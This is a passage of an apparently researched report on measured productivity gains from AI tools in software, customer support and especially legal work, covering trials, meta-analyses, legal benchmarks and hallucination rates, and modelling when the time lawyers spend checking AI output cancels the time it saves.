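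Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers in early 2026 at Microsoft, which sells one of the two agents studied. Engineers who adopted an agent got about 24 percent more code changes accepted into the company's software than they would have otherwise, and the increase lasted through the four months of the study. They already had older AI assistants, so this gain came on top of any from those. But the engineers chose whether to use the agents, so the researchers had to estimate what they would have done without them.

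Murphy-Hill and colleagues mention an earlier trial in which 16 developers brought their own work and took 19 percent longer to do it with AI.

### What the pooled studies show

The results vary so much that a reader could find a trial to support almost any view. A meta-analysis combines many studies into a single estimate. Researchers convert the results to a common scale, such as the percentage change in output, and average them, giving more weight to precise studies, which are usually the large ones. They also measure how much the results vary. If the effect were the same in every study, the results would differ only by chance. Larger differences than chance would produce mean that the effect itself changes with the task, the tool or the people.

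*The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) combines more than 1,000 estimates from 45 papers and reports an average gain of 17 percent. The figure compares people who used AI for a task with people who did not, and it mixes speed with quality. It applies to the task, not to the whole job.

The average productivity gain depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. A simple mean of the estimates gives 26 percent. A method that assumes the true effect is the same everywhere gives 1.5 percent, probably because a few very precise estimates close to zero dominate the result. Coupé and Wu reject that assumption because nearly all the variation between estimates reflects real differences rather than chance.

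Coupé and Wu also looked for publication bias, which arises when researchers are less likely to publish studies that find nothing. The less precise estimates tended to show larger gains, as one would expect if small studies with weak results went unpublished. One standard correction cuts the average to 7.4 percent, while another, which they prefer, leaves it at 17 percent. The 20 papers that put a percentage in their abstracts report an average gain of 33 percent, which is a less reliable guide than either corrected average.

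For programming alone, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 results from 14 studies. It estimated that AI raised average output by 0.33 standard deviations (Hedges' g). If developers' output follows a bell curve, the average developer with AI would do better than about 63 percent of developers without it, compared with 50 percent if AI had no effect. The margin of error runs from 0.09 to 0.58 standard deviations, or from about 54 to 72 percent of developers.

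That margin describes the average across settings, but individual settings vary far more. A rough calculation from the variation that Maier and colleagues report suggests that AI would lower output in about one setting in four. The effect also varied with where the study took place. Laboratory experiments, which used short and tidy tasks, gave an effect of 0.73. Studies inside companies gave 0.19 and studies of open-source projects 0.01, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Only three of the studies took place in companies, so the estimate for ordinary employment is especially uncertain. Still, a laboratory result for any occupation probably overstates what its workers gain on the job.

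Maier and colleagues found no rise in the average gain as studies accumulated between 2022 and 2025, even though models improved greatly. This seems to contradict Merali, who found that newer models save more time. Merali's evidence is better on this point because participants did comparable tasks with different models in one trial. The programming studies differ in tasks and settings as well as models, so a shift towards harder tests could hide the benefit of better models. Neither result shows how much today's agents help with work that takes days.

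### Which tasks gain most

Large gains tend to occur where workers are inexperienced, many cases are similar, feedback is quick and errors do little harm. The evidence is strongest for inexperience. In customer support, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36 percent more problems per hour with an AI tool, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing and did slightly worse on quality. Agents with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool spreads the best agents' methods to everyone else, so the best agents have little to learn from it.

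Other trials also found larger gains among less skilled or less educated workers. In Noy and Zhang's trial, weaker writers became faster and better, while stronger ones only became faster. Cruces and colleagues report that at Boston Consulting Group, consultants in the weaker half improved by about 43 percent and those in the stronger half by 17 percent. In Cruces and colleagues' own trial, AI closed three quarters of the gap between more and less educated participants. Of the 26 papers in Coupé and Wu's collection that report who gained most, 16 found that the less skilled or less experienced did.

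Beginners and weaker performers do not always gain most from AI. Cruces and colleagues cite Daniotti and colleagues, who found gains mainly among experienced developers in data on more than 160,000 software developers. They also cite a field experiment by Otis and colleagues in Kenya, where AI advice helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well and hurt those who were doing badly. Beginners may benefit most when AI can produce a good answer by itself, and least when someone has to judge whether the answer is good. That would reconcile these findings, but none of the trials tested it directly.

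A beginner can use AI to match an expert's output without understanding it as well as an expert would. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game with either an agent that wrote the code or a chatbot that gave only general snippets. Novices with the agent produced code as accurate as that of stronger programmers. But agent users overall understood their own code much less than chatbot users did, and novices understood it least.

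The evidence that AI helps most with work made up of many similar cases comes mostly from the customer-support study, where the gain did not simply rise with how common a problem was. AI cut the length of chats by about 10 percent for the most common problems, 14 percent for moderately rare ones, and 11 percent for the rarest. The gain was largest for moderately rare problems because the tool had enough examples to learn from, while agents had less experience with them than with everyday problems. These results come from one company and one early model, and a current model trained on far more text may handle rare problems better.

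The idea that AI helps more where feedback is quick is a conjecture, because none of these trials gave some people quick feedback and others slow feedback on the same task. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose argument Fruits and Stout summarise, expects far smaller gains from AI on tasks that depend on judgement in context than on tasks that are easy for AI to learn because the result can be checked objectively. For example, a support agent learns within the hour whether a customer can log in, and a programmer can run the code, but a consultant may wait years to learn whether a strategy was right.

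When the customer-support tool broke down, agents who had followed its suggestions closely still handled chats faster than before they had it, while agents who had mostly ignored it did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the first group had learned by seeing how customers reacted. But agents chose how closely to follow the tool, and outages were rare, so the evidence is only suggestive.

No trial here tested how the consequences of errors affect the gains either, because mistakes had minor consequences for nearly everyone who took part. A consultant who picked the wrong brand cost no client any money, and a bad press release cost its writer part of a bonus. Noy and Zhang considered tasks that required accurate facts, but decided that these would either feel artificial or take evaluators too long to check. Their 40 percent time saving therefore reflects almost no time spent on checking.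 Where mistakes have serious consequences, people have to spend more of the saved time looking for them, and these trials cannot show how much of the gain would remain.

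## Controlled trials on legal tasks

In controlled trials on legal tasks, AI has usually cut completion time by 12 to 37 percent. That is close to the reduction among consultants and smaller than the reduction on short writing assignments. Quality has improved less consistently. Nearly all the participants were law students, and the few studies of practising lawyers and judges rely on weaker comparisons.

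### GPT-4 on junior lawyers' work

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of a large language model on legal analysis, run in the summer of 2023. Students and recent graduates of the University of Minnesota Law School had about two hours of training on GPT-4, then completed four assignments typical of a junior lawyer's work. They drafted a complaint, which is the document that opens a lawsuit, and a two-page contract between a homeowner and a house painter. They also researched the law and wrote a page for an employee handbook on the right to take breaks to pump breast milk. Finally, they used four supplied court cases to write a memo advising a client whether to put an allergen warning on a product.

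The researchers randomly split participants into two groups, and 59 people finished. One group could use GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, and the other could use it for the handbook and the memo, so everyone worked both with and without it. Participants timed themselves, earned a flat fee, and were told to work as if for a client who wanted a small bill. Professors graded the work on the law school's 4.0 scale without knowing who had used GPT-4.

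| Assignment | Minutes without GPT-4 | Minutes with GPT-4 | Cut in time (%) | Change in grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 161 | 122 | 24 | +0.17 |
| Contract | 70 | 48 | 32 | +0.24 |
| Employee handbook | 37 | 29 | 21 | +0.07 |
| Client memo | 244 | 216 | 12 | −0.07 |

The time savings are statistically significant for all four assignments, but the improvement in grade is significant only for the contract. The simple average of the four time savings is 22 percent, the figure del Rio-Chanona and colleagues quote in their review. Total time fell by 19 percent, from about eight and a half hours to just under seven, because the longest assignment had the smallest percentage saving. Output per hour therefore rose by about 23 percent.

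The differences between assignments are less certain than the averages. The group that had GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract showed larger gains in both time and grades. If those students were slightly faster and better to begin with, the results would overstate GPT-4's help on their two assignments and understate it on the other two. The groups' first-semester grades were almost identical, at 3.35 and 3.34, so any such difference was probably small. Everyone did the memo last, and Choi and colleagues accept that the order may have affected the results. Averaging across all four assignments cancels out a difference between the groups and gives a grade improvement of about 0.10 on an unaided average of 3.07.

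Weaker students gained most in quality, though only on the complaint and the contract. On the complaint, a student who scored one grade point above a classmate on another assignment could expect to score 0.66 points higher without GPT-4, but only 0.16 points higher with it. GPT-4 saved slow and fast workers roughly the same amount of time.

### A reasoning model and a legal research tool

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested whether two newer tools also improve quality. One was o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, from the legal technology company vLex. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches a collection of legal sources and has a language model answer based on what it finds. It also supplies ready-made prompts.

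In October 2024, 127 students from the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan each did six assignments. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* lists them:

- an email to a client
- a legal memo for a partner
- a non-disclosure agreement
- a motion to consolidate, which asks a judge to combine related lawsuits
- a persuasive letter about whether a clause barring someone from working for a competitor was enforceable
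- a written analysis of a complaint

At least one of the researchers and a practising lawyer wrote each assignment.

*The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), the trial's entry in the public AEA RCT Registry, says that a computer sorted students into three groups, which went through the conditions in different orders. Every student did two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. With 127 students, each combination of assignment and condition had about 42, too few to detect small effects. The researchers registered the trial in December 2024, after the students had finished, so the entry offers less protection than usual against choosing measures to suit the results.

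Law professors scored each piece from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, without knowing which tool, if any, the student had used. The average of the five scores was the measure of overall quality. Students reported how long they took.

LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives the ranges from the March 2025 working paper, and Law360 reports which assignments each tool helped with.

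| Result, compared with no AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments with higher overall quality | Memo, complaint analysis, motion, persuasive letter | Memo, complaint analysis, motion, client email |
| Size of the quality gain | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Cut in time, on five of the six assignments | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Instances of invented material (4 without AI) | 11 | 3 |

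Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis on three assignments, but it improved accuracy only on the complaint analysis, where everything the student needed was in one document. Vincent AI lowered accuracy on one assignment. Clients benefit from a clearer memo, but accuracy matters more to them. GPT-4 similarly made recommendations more coherent but less often correct in the Boston Consulting Group trial.

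Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, whereas in the trial a year earlier GPT-4 had helped most with the house painter's contract. Non-disclosure agreements follow standard forms that are easy to find, so students without AI may already have had a good template to copy. With only one contract in each trial, the difference could also be due to chance.

Each student did two assignments under each condition, which gives about 254 pieces of work per condition. That works out to about four instances of invented material per hundred pieces with o1-preview, compared with one or two with Vincent AI or no AI. Johnston notes in *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)* that o1-preview occasionally made up whole cases. Vincent AI did not, and it worked best when the assignment clearly set out a narrow issue.

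Students misjudged what each tool had done for them. They thought o1-preview was better for speed and Vincent AI better for quality, but the largest quality gains came with o1-preview and the largest time saving with Vincent AI. These were people who had used both tools within the previous month, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask workers to rate their own gains. (In the GPT-4 trial, students did correctly rank the assignments on which AI had helped most.)

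Schwarcz and colleagues state that two law firms and the two law schools paid for the research. OpenAI and vLex gave free access to their tools but no money.

### Quality points per minute

The journal version reports that AI raised productivity by 50 to 130 percent on five of the six assignments. Those gains are several times larger than the time savings because the researchers define productivity as the overall quality score divided by the minutes taken. Suppose a student without AI takes 120 minutes to write a memo that scores 4, and a student with AI takes 90 minutes to write one that scores 4.8. Quality is 20 percent higher and time is 25 percent lower, but points per minute rise 60 percent, from 0.033 to 0.053.

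Press reports often give other figures, 38 to 115 percent for Vincent AI and 34 to 140 percent for o1-preview. These figures come from the working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, which the journal article has replaced.

The gains look too large even on this definition. In the working paper, o1-preview's biggest improvement in quality and its biggest cut in time were both 28 percent. If both had occurred on the same assignment, points per minute would have risen by 78 percent, not 140. The researchers probably calculated the ratio for each student and then averaged the ratios, which gives fast workers a lot of weight. For example, if two students both score 5, one in 20 minutes and the other in 100, the average of their ratios is 0.15 points per minute, but together they earned 10 points in 120 minutes, or 0.083 points per minute. A few students who hand in the AI's draft almost unchanged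 can therefore raise the average a lot.

The measure can also rank bad work above good work if the bad work is done quickly. Because the lowest possible score is 1, a useless memo written in ten minutes gets 0.1 points per minute, while an excellent one that scores 6 after 90 minutes gets 0.067, though any client would prefer the excellent one. It is safer to keep time and quality separate when comparing lawyers with other occupations. On the five assignments that AI sped up, the time savings alone raise output per hour by 14 to 39 percent with o1-preview and 16 to 59 percent with Vincent AI.

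### Reading documents and checking facts

Lawyers also read a great deal, and two trials tested whether AI makes them faster at it. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students found passages in complaints and judged the complaints' quality. Each student saw the text with AI highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time by 30 percent without reducing quality. The summary alone made no difference, and adding it to the highlighting reduced the time saved. A likely reason is that highlights show readers the relevant lines, whereas a summary leaves them to find those lines themselves. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher, and the trial used an AI model already in commercial use.

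For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, which checks up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year in debt-collection cases. A default judgment is a ruling for the person who sued when the other side never responds. The court's staff attorneys have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements, for example that the debt is not too old to sue over. The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that looks through the filings, suggests whether each requirement is met, and quotes the passages it relied on.

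Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and were randomly assigned to review cases with or without an AI assistant. Each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The website recorded the time, so the figures don't depend on students' memory. Students with the assistant took 26 percent less time per requirement on average, about 37 seconds instead of 49, and were roughly 94 percent accurate, compared with 88 percent for those without it.

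The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a fact. They found the date of the debtor's last payment in 34 percent less time with 47 percent fewer errors, and the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt in 30 percent less time with 62 percent fewer errors. The time saving was smaller, and could have been due to chance, where they had to reason about whether the documents proved every sale of the debt from one company to the next (18 percent), or where the answer was in one obvious place (7 percent). Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when checking an answer is quicker than finding it. That would also fit the small saving on the client memo in the GPT-4 trial, since a lawyer can hardly check advice based on four cases without reading them.

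Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. Students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven groups of requirements. The differences were small enough to be chance, but they are in the opposite direction from Merali's trial, in which people made the best models' answers worse. The quotations may have helped, because students could check a recommendation against the filing in seconds.

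The students had more than twice the four minutes that court staff have, and a checklist that the court does not use as standard. Even without AI, they were stricter than the court, which had turned down none of 92 randomly chosen requests, although six had defects that should have blocked judgment. An assistant might therefore prevent more errors in the real court than it did in the trial, but it would probably save less time, because staff already spend so little.

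### Judges and practising lawyers

Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, reports that J.J. Prescott, who worked on the trial of o1-preview and Vincent AI, hopes law firms and companies will run their own evaluations. The largest study of working legal professionals so far took place in Pakistan's courts. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), the researchers and Pakistan's judiciary built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that draws on about 128,000 Pakistani court opinions and 943 statutes. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, to three groups: 1,197 received JudgeGPT and six evening classes on how to use it in their work, 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and 182 took the general course without JudgeGPT.

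Training greatly increased the use of JudgeGPT. Judges who took classes on the tool sent it about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for judges who had access but took only the general course. Trained judges also used it more to improve and summarise text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where answers take longer to verify.

Because Pakistan publishes the number of cases resolved by district rather than by judge, Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had joined the JudgeGPT classes in March 2024. In the median district, where the share was about 20 percent, courts resolved 1,848 more cases that year (6.3 percent) than they would have with no trained judges. The rate of appeals fell very slightly, and judges did not report working longer hours.

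This is the only study here that measures finished legal work in a real institution, but the 6.3 percent estimate is probably too high. If the trained judges accounted for the whole increase, each must have resolved about 30 percent more cases while sending JudgeGPT only about five prompts a week. They may have used other chatbots too, since more than half of the judges without JudgeGPT said they frequently used generative AI. Or something else may have changed in those districts. The researchers randomly assigned judges, not districts, and have only one year of results, though they found that the districts were similar beforehand.

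The judges' writing apparently did not get worse. Mehmood and colleagues had GPT compare opinions that each judge wrote before and after the courses. GPT preferred the later opinion in about 59 percent of pairs for judges trained on JudgeGPT, against 42 percent for those without it. Two Pakistani lawyers who compared a sample of the pairs agreed with GPT 71 percent of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other.

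Evidence on practising lawyers is thinner. Chien and Kim (2025), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave 91 people who work in legal aid up to two months of access to paid AI tools. Afterwards 90 percent said they were more productive, but only a quarter described the increase as medium to high, according to Law360's *Study sees promise for gen AI tools in closing justice gap*. The study had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much faster anyone worked. Chien and Kim did randomise extra help, such as office hours and examples from colleagues, and participants who received it did significantly better on a range of measures. The Pakistani judges also got more out of the tools with support. Most participants kept to uses where a mistake would do limited harm, such as summaries, first drafts, preliminary research and turning legal language into plain English.

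The law firm Ashurst ran its own five-month trial and found that AI cut its lawyers' drafting time by half, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers' Drafting Time in Half, UK's Ashurst Says*. That is a bigger saving than in any of the student trials. Ashurst's lawyers may have been better at using the tools, but the firm was not a neutral judge, because it was testing software for its own use and publicised the result.

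### Comparison with other occupations

The table compares the student trials with the main results from other fields and converts time savings into output per hour. It also includes one trial from public administration, *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), in which AI helped with a document-based task.

| Study and work | Cut in time | Rise in output per hour | Quality |
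|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, four legal assignments | 12% to 32% | 13% to 47% | Grades about 3% higher |
| Schwarcz and colleagues, o1-preview, five of six legal assignments | 12% to 28% | 14% to 39% | 10% to 28% higher on four |
| Schwarcz and colleagues, Vincent AI, five of six legal assignments | 14% to 37% | 16% to 59% | 8% to 15% higher on four |
| Nielsen and colleagues, reading complaints with highlights | 30% | 43% | No change |
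| Worledge and colleagues, default judgments | 26% | 35% | Accuracy 6% higher |
| Noy and Zhang, short writing tasks | 40% | 67% | 18% higher |
| *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, documents | 34% | 52% | 17% higher |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, shoe launch | 25% | 34% | About 32% higher |
| Cui and colleagues, software | Not measured | 26%, if hours stayed the same | Not captured |
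| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer support | Not measured | 15% | Little change |

Time savings on legal tasks are smaller than those on short writing tasks where nobody had to look anything up, close to those in consulting, and larger than the gain in customer support. But the law students were doing set exercises, while the support agents and software developers were doing their ordinary jobs, and laboratory gains tend to shrink in the workplace.

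Early trials found smaller quality gains in law than in other work. The fairest comparison is between the trials by Choi and colleagues and by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, because both tested GPT-4 in 2023. Total time fell by 19 percent in law and 25 percent in consulting, but quality rose by about 3 percent in law and 32 percent in consulting. Law school grades cluster in a narrow band, which makes percentage changes look small, but even in standard deviations the average improvement in law was only about 0.2, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 in the Argentine trial by Cruces and colleagues. The later quality gains of 8 to 28 percent in law with o1-preview and Vincent AI are much closer to those in writing and consulting.

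AI also fails on some tasks in every field. In the public-sector trial, it lowered quality by 12 percent on a task involving data and saved no significant time. No legal assignment had results that poor, although the researchers designed none of them to mislead the AI, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues did with their task of choosing a brand. These results give no reason to rank law last on tasks of this kind.

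### What the trials leave out

Most of the participants were students, who have little experience and no files of their own to work from. An experienced lawyer who can adapt last month's lease in 20 minutes has much less time to save. The quality of her work would probably also improve less, since stronger students improved least. The participants in the study by Choi and colleagues were volunteers from a selective law school who wanted to try AI, and they may have been keener on the technology and better at using it than the average lawyer.

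Beginners may also learn from using AI, which a trial of a single assignment cannot measure. In a more recent randomised trial by Schwarcz, described in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, law students who used AI early in a legal analysis did better on later stages, even after losing access to it. Using AI to revise finished analysis carried more risk.

The longest assignment in the GPT-4 trial took about four hours, whereas a lawsuit can last years and fill thousands of pages. Students were given the facts, so they did not have to question a client who left out something embarrassing or start again because the client changed her mind. They could also paste everything into the tool, since the cases were fictional or, in the Los Angeles study, the records were public. A lawyer with a confidential file may first need permission or a tool approved by her firm,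 or may not be able to use AI on it at all.

The students were also not accountable for their mistakes, so they had less reason to check their work than a lawyer who could face sanctions from a judge. Their work with o1-preview contained 11 instances of invented material even after whatever checking they did. Thorough checking could use up much of the time saved. On the client memo in the GPT-4 trial, an extra half hour would have cancelled the saving.

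However, participants used models from 2023 to 2025, and newer models saved more time in Merali's trial. If legal work follows the same trend, today's models would save more time than GPT-4 or o1-preview did.

These savings also apply only to text work, which made up 23 percent of billed hours at the largest firms in Remus and Levy's invoices. If lawyers at those firms cut their time on this work by 19 to 26 percent, as students did on the tasks in the trials by Choi and colleagues and by Worledge and colleagues, they would save 4 to 6 percent of their billed hours. American legal workers reported saving 3.5 percent of their hours in the spring of 2026.

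## AI errors in legal work and the cost of checking

Unlike the students in the controlled trials, a practising lawyer must answer to a client or a judge for her work, so AI saves her time only if she can check its output faster than she could do the work herself. That depends on how often the models make mistakes and how hard the mistakes are to find.

### How well current models do legal work

The best models do well on short legal questions. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Claude Fable 5 first in October 2026 on LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning tasks with answer keys. It answered 88.6 percent correctly, and the next two models scored within 0.3 points of it. All three took 9 to 13 seconds per answer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that these scores measure reasoning on questions that someone with legal skills has prepared. They are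 therefore a reasonable guide for a lawyer who prepares the question herself, but not for people who represent themselves in court.

In May 2026 Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, released the Legal Agent Benchmark to test models on the long, messy assignments lawyers usually handle. In one task, a model receives the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy and must write a report on which of them restrict a change of owner. AI judges mark each finished document against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and the model completes the task only if it meets every one. Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, which explains the test, gives an example with 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. Mercor argues that the strict marking is justified because one important omission from a due diligence memo can change the economics of a deal or force a lawyer to redo the analysis.

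Scores on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark have risen quickly. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that the best model completed 7.1 percent of Harvey's private tasks in May. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported a best score of 14.2 percent in July, though 13 of the 28 models completed no tasks. In November, Gemini 4 Argon completed 27.1 percent in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*. The three organisations ran the test differently, and Harvey has since deleted 17 criteria that no model could have met, so the rise is not entirely due to better models.

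Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3 percent of the criteria but failed nearly three tasks in four, because a single miss fails the whole task. A model that met each criterion 96.3 percent of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all 57 in Mercor's example only about 12 percent of the time, and would miss two on average. To complete nine such tasks in ten, it would need to meet each criterion 99.8 percent of the time. A lawyer who receives work of this standard has a nearly finished document with a couple of faults, and she has to read all of it because she doesn't know where they are.

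Neither leaderboard gives a score for human lawyers, who would surely miss some of the 57 points too, so a score of 27 percent does not mean AI does worse than a junior lawyer. The scores could also be too generous. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells a competing product and has its own benchmark, argues that yes-or-no criteria can hide failures that an experienced attorney would notice when reading the document as a whole.

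One such failure is inventing information. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the judges also compare each document with the files the model received. A task scores zero if the document contains a "material hallucination", an invention that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The table shows five of the 15 highest-scoring entries.

| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Criteria met (%) | Material hallucinations per task |
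|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 20.8 | 94.4 | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 15.0 | 93.8 | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 13.1 | 95.5 | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 8.9 | 96.0 | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 7.2 | 91.0 | 0.75 |

Astra for Law misled the reader about once in 33 tasks and Muse Spark more than once per task, but Muse Spark met a larger share of the criteria. A document can therefore cover nearly everything a lawyer asked for and still contain false statements. Because error rates differ so much between models, a lawyer who found one unreliable may have learned little about the others.

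Broader tests are less informative about law. OpenAI's GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations, and *JudgmentBench* (2026) notes that it includes legal work and relies on comparisons between finished products. Artificial Analysis runs a current version in which judges compare pairs of answers without knowing their source, and it ranks the models by the results. Such a ranking doesn't show whether a lawyer could send the work to a client.

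UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that AI legal research tools from 2024 hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Those rates are out of date, and the best current models rarely invent anything when they work from a set of files. But the two measurements are not directly comparable, because Magesh and colleagues asked questions about the law, whereas Artificial Analysis checks documents against the files supplied. A model that rarely invents anything when working from a stack of contracts may still do so more often in case-law research. In April 2026, in a case involving a lawyer who had used Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal company supplies the tool.

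### Why some errors take longer to find

An invented case is the best-known error and the easiest to catch. With a free tool from the Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, a lawyer can check in minutes whether a cited case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) adds that developers can check every citation in a brief at once against more than 18 million citations in the project's collection.

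Checking whether a real case supports the point it is cited for takes much longer, because someone has to open the decision and read it. If a brief cites 20 cases and the lawyer needs ten minutes to find and read the relevant part of each, that check alone takes three hours and 20 minutes. A lawyer who writes her own brief has usually read the cases already as part of her research, but if she starts from an AI draft, she still has to spend that time.

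Some lawyers evidently try to avoid the cost of checking. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute over legal fees, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants complained that a brief contained invented quotations. The other side's lawyer admitted that he had used AI to revise the brief without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. He had removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, evidently without rereading them, even though the defendants had told him which ones to look at. He chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had adopted an AI policy and trained over 200 staff. The judge made him pay $2,500 himself, Brinsa reports, but did not penalise the firm.

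Missed authority is a decision or statute that should be in the document but isn't. With no citation to check, the lawyer can find the omission only by already knowing the law or redoing the research. A citator, a database that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, will flag a cited case that a higher court has overturned, but it cannot flag a case the document doesn't cite.

The last kind of error is a failure to follow instructions, which is what the lawyer in Anthropic's survey complained about. Suppose a lawyer asks AI to update the payment terms in a contract, and it also rewords the clause that limits her client's liability. The new clause may read well, so she will notice the change only if she compares the two versions line by line. Tracked changes can make this quick, but a draft written from scratch has no earlier version to compare, so she has to check it against each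 of her instructions.

A document can also follow its instructions and cite real cases correctly, yet argue the case badly. Hicks cites Harvey's tests of AI-written briefs, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Hicks thinks only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can catch these errors.

Invented cases are quicker to check for than misdescribed ones, and they probably also come to light more often. In May 2026 the database of AI hallucinations in court kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 15 decisions from the previous two weeks in which the party using AI was a lawyer. Eleven involved at least one invented case, three involved only false quotations, and one had no classification. Four of the 11 also involved a real case that the lawyer had misdescribed, but none of the 15 involved a misdescribed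 case alone. The sample is small, but the pattern would be expected if judges and opponents mostly discover AI errors through invented cases, since a brief that only misdescribes real cases may be taken for ordinary poor work.

The kinds of errors AI makes in legal work could be changing. In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed that these errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If better models eliminate invented cases first, the errors that remain will be the ones that take longest to find.

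### When checking uses up the saving

A simple formula shows when AI saves time. Let U be the time the work takes without AI, G the time to generate a draft, C the time to check it, p the chance that the draft is too poor to use, and R the time to redo the work in that case. On average, AI saves time when

G + C + p × R < U

Suppose a memo takes a lawyer five hours without AI. With AI, she spends half an hour generating a draft and two hours checking it, and there is a 30 percent chance that she has to start again and spend the full five hours. The expected total is four hours (0.5 + 2 + 0.3 × 5), so she saves 20 percent. If checking takes three hours, the expected total is five hours and she saves nothing.

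| Scenario | Checking (hours) | Chance of redoing (%) | Expected total (hours) | Time saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2 | 30 | 4.0 | 20 |
| Slower checking | 3 | 30 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Better model, same checking | 2 | 5 | 2.75 | 45 |
| Perfect model, same checking | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Better model, faster checking | 1 | 5 | 1.75 | 65 |

A better model helps the lawyer a lot at first, because it removes the cases in which she has to start again. But as long as she spends two hours checking, she cannot save more than half her time, even if the model never makes a mistake. She can save more only by checking faster.

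There is good evidence on how long AI generation takes and what it costs. In Vals AI's run of the Legal Agent Benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon took about 29 minutes and cost $10.55 per task. A lawyer doesn't have to watch it work, so most of the half hour in the example is time she spends collecting the files and writing the instructions.

The chance of having to redo work is harder to estimate. Gemini 4 Argon failed 73 percent of tasks under the strict marking, but a lawyer who finds two missing points out of 57 will usually add them rather than throw the document away. In the example, with a 73 percent chance of a fault, AI still saves time if the average repair takes less than about three hours and 25 minutes. If the average repair takes one hour, the lawyer saves 35 percent of her time. A missing point may take ten minutes to add or may undermine the whole analysis, depending on the document,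 and the benchmark does not record which.

Checking time matters most but has the weakest evidence. The trials on legal tasks recorded total time without separating out checking. In the 2023 trial of GPT-4, generating, checking and rewriting the client memo together took 88 percent as long as writing it unaided. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that double-checking can consume the hours AI saves, but gives no measurement. The two and three hours in the example are therefore assumptions, and lower values could give a much larger saving with the same formula.

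The formula also assumes that people check AI output and catch every error. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who filed an invented precedent, promised not to do it again, and then did. A March 2026 paper cited by Axios found that service workers also neglected to check AI output, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. A worker who skips the check will report a large time saving but leave extra work for whoever finds the mistake. In litigation, that is often the opposing lawyer, who has to search for a case that does not exist.

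### Court sanctions

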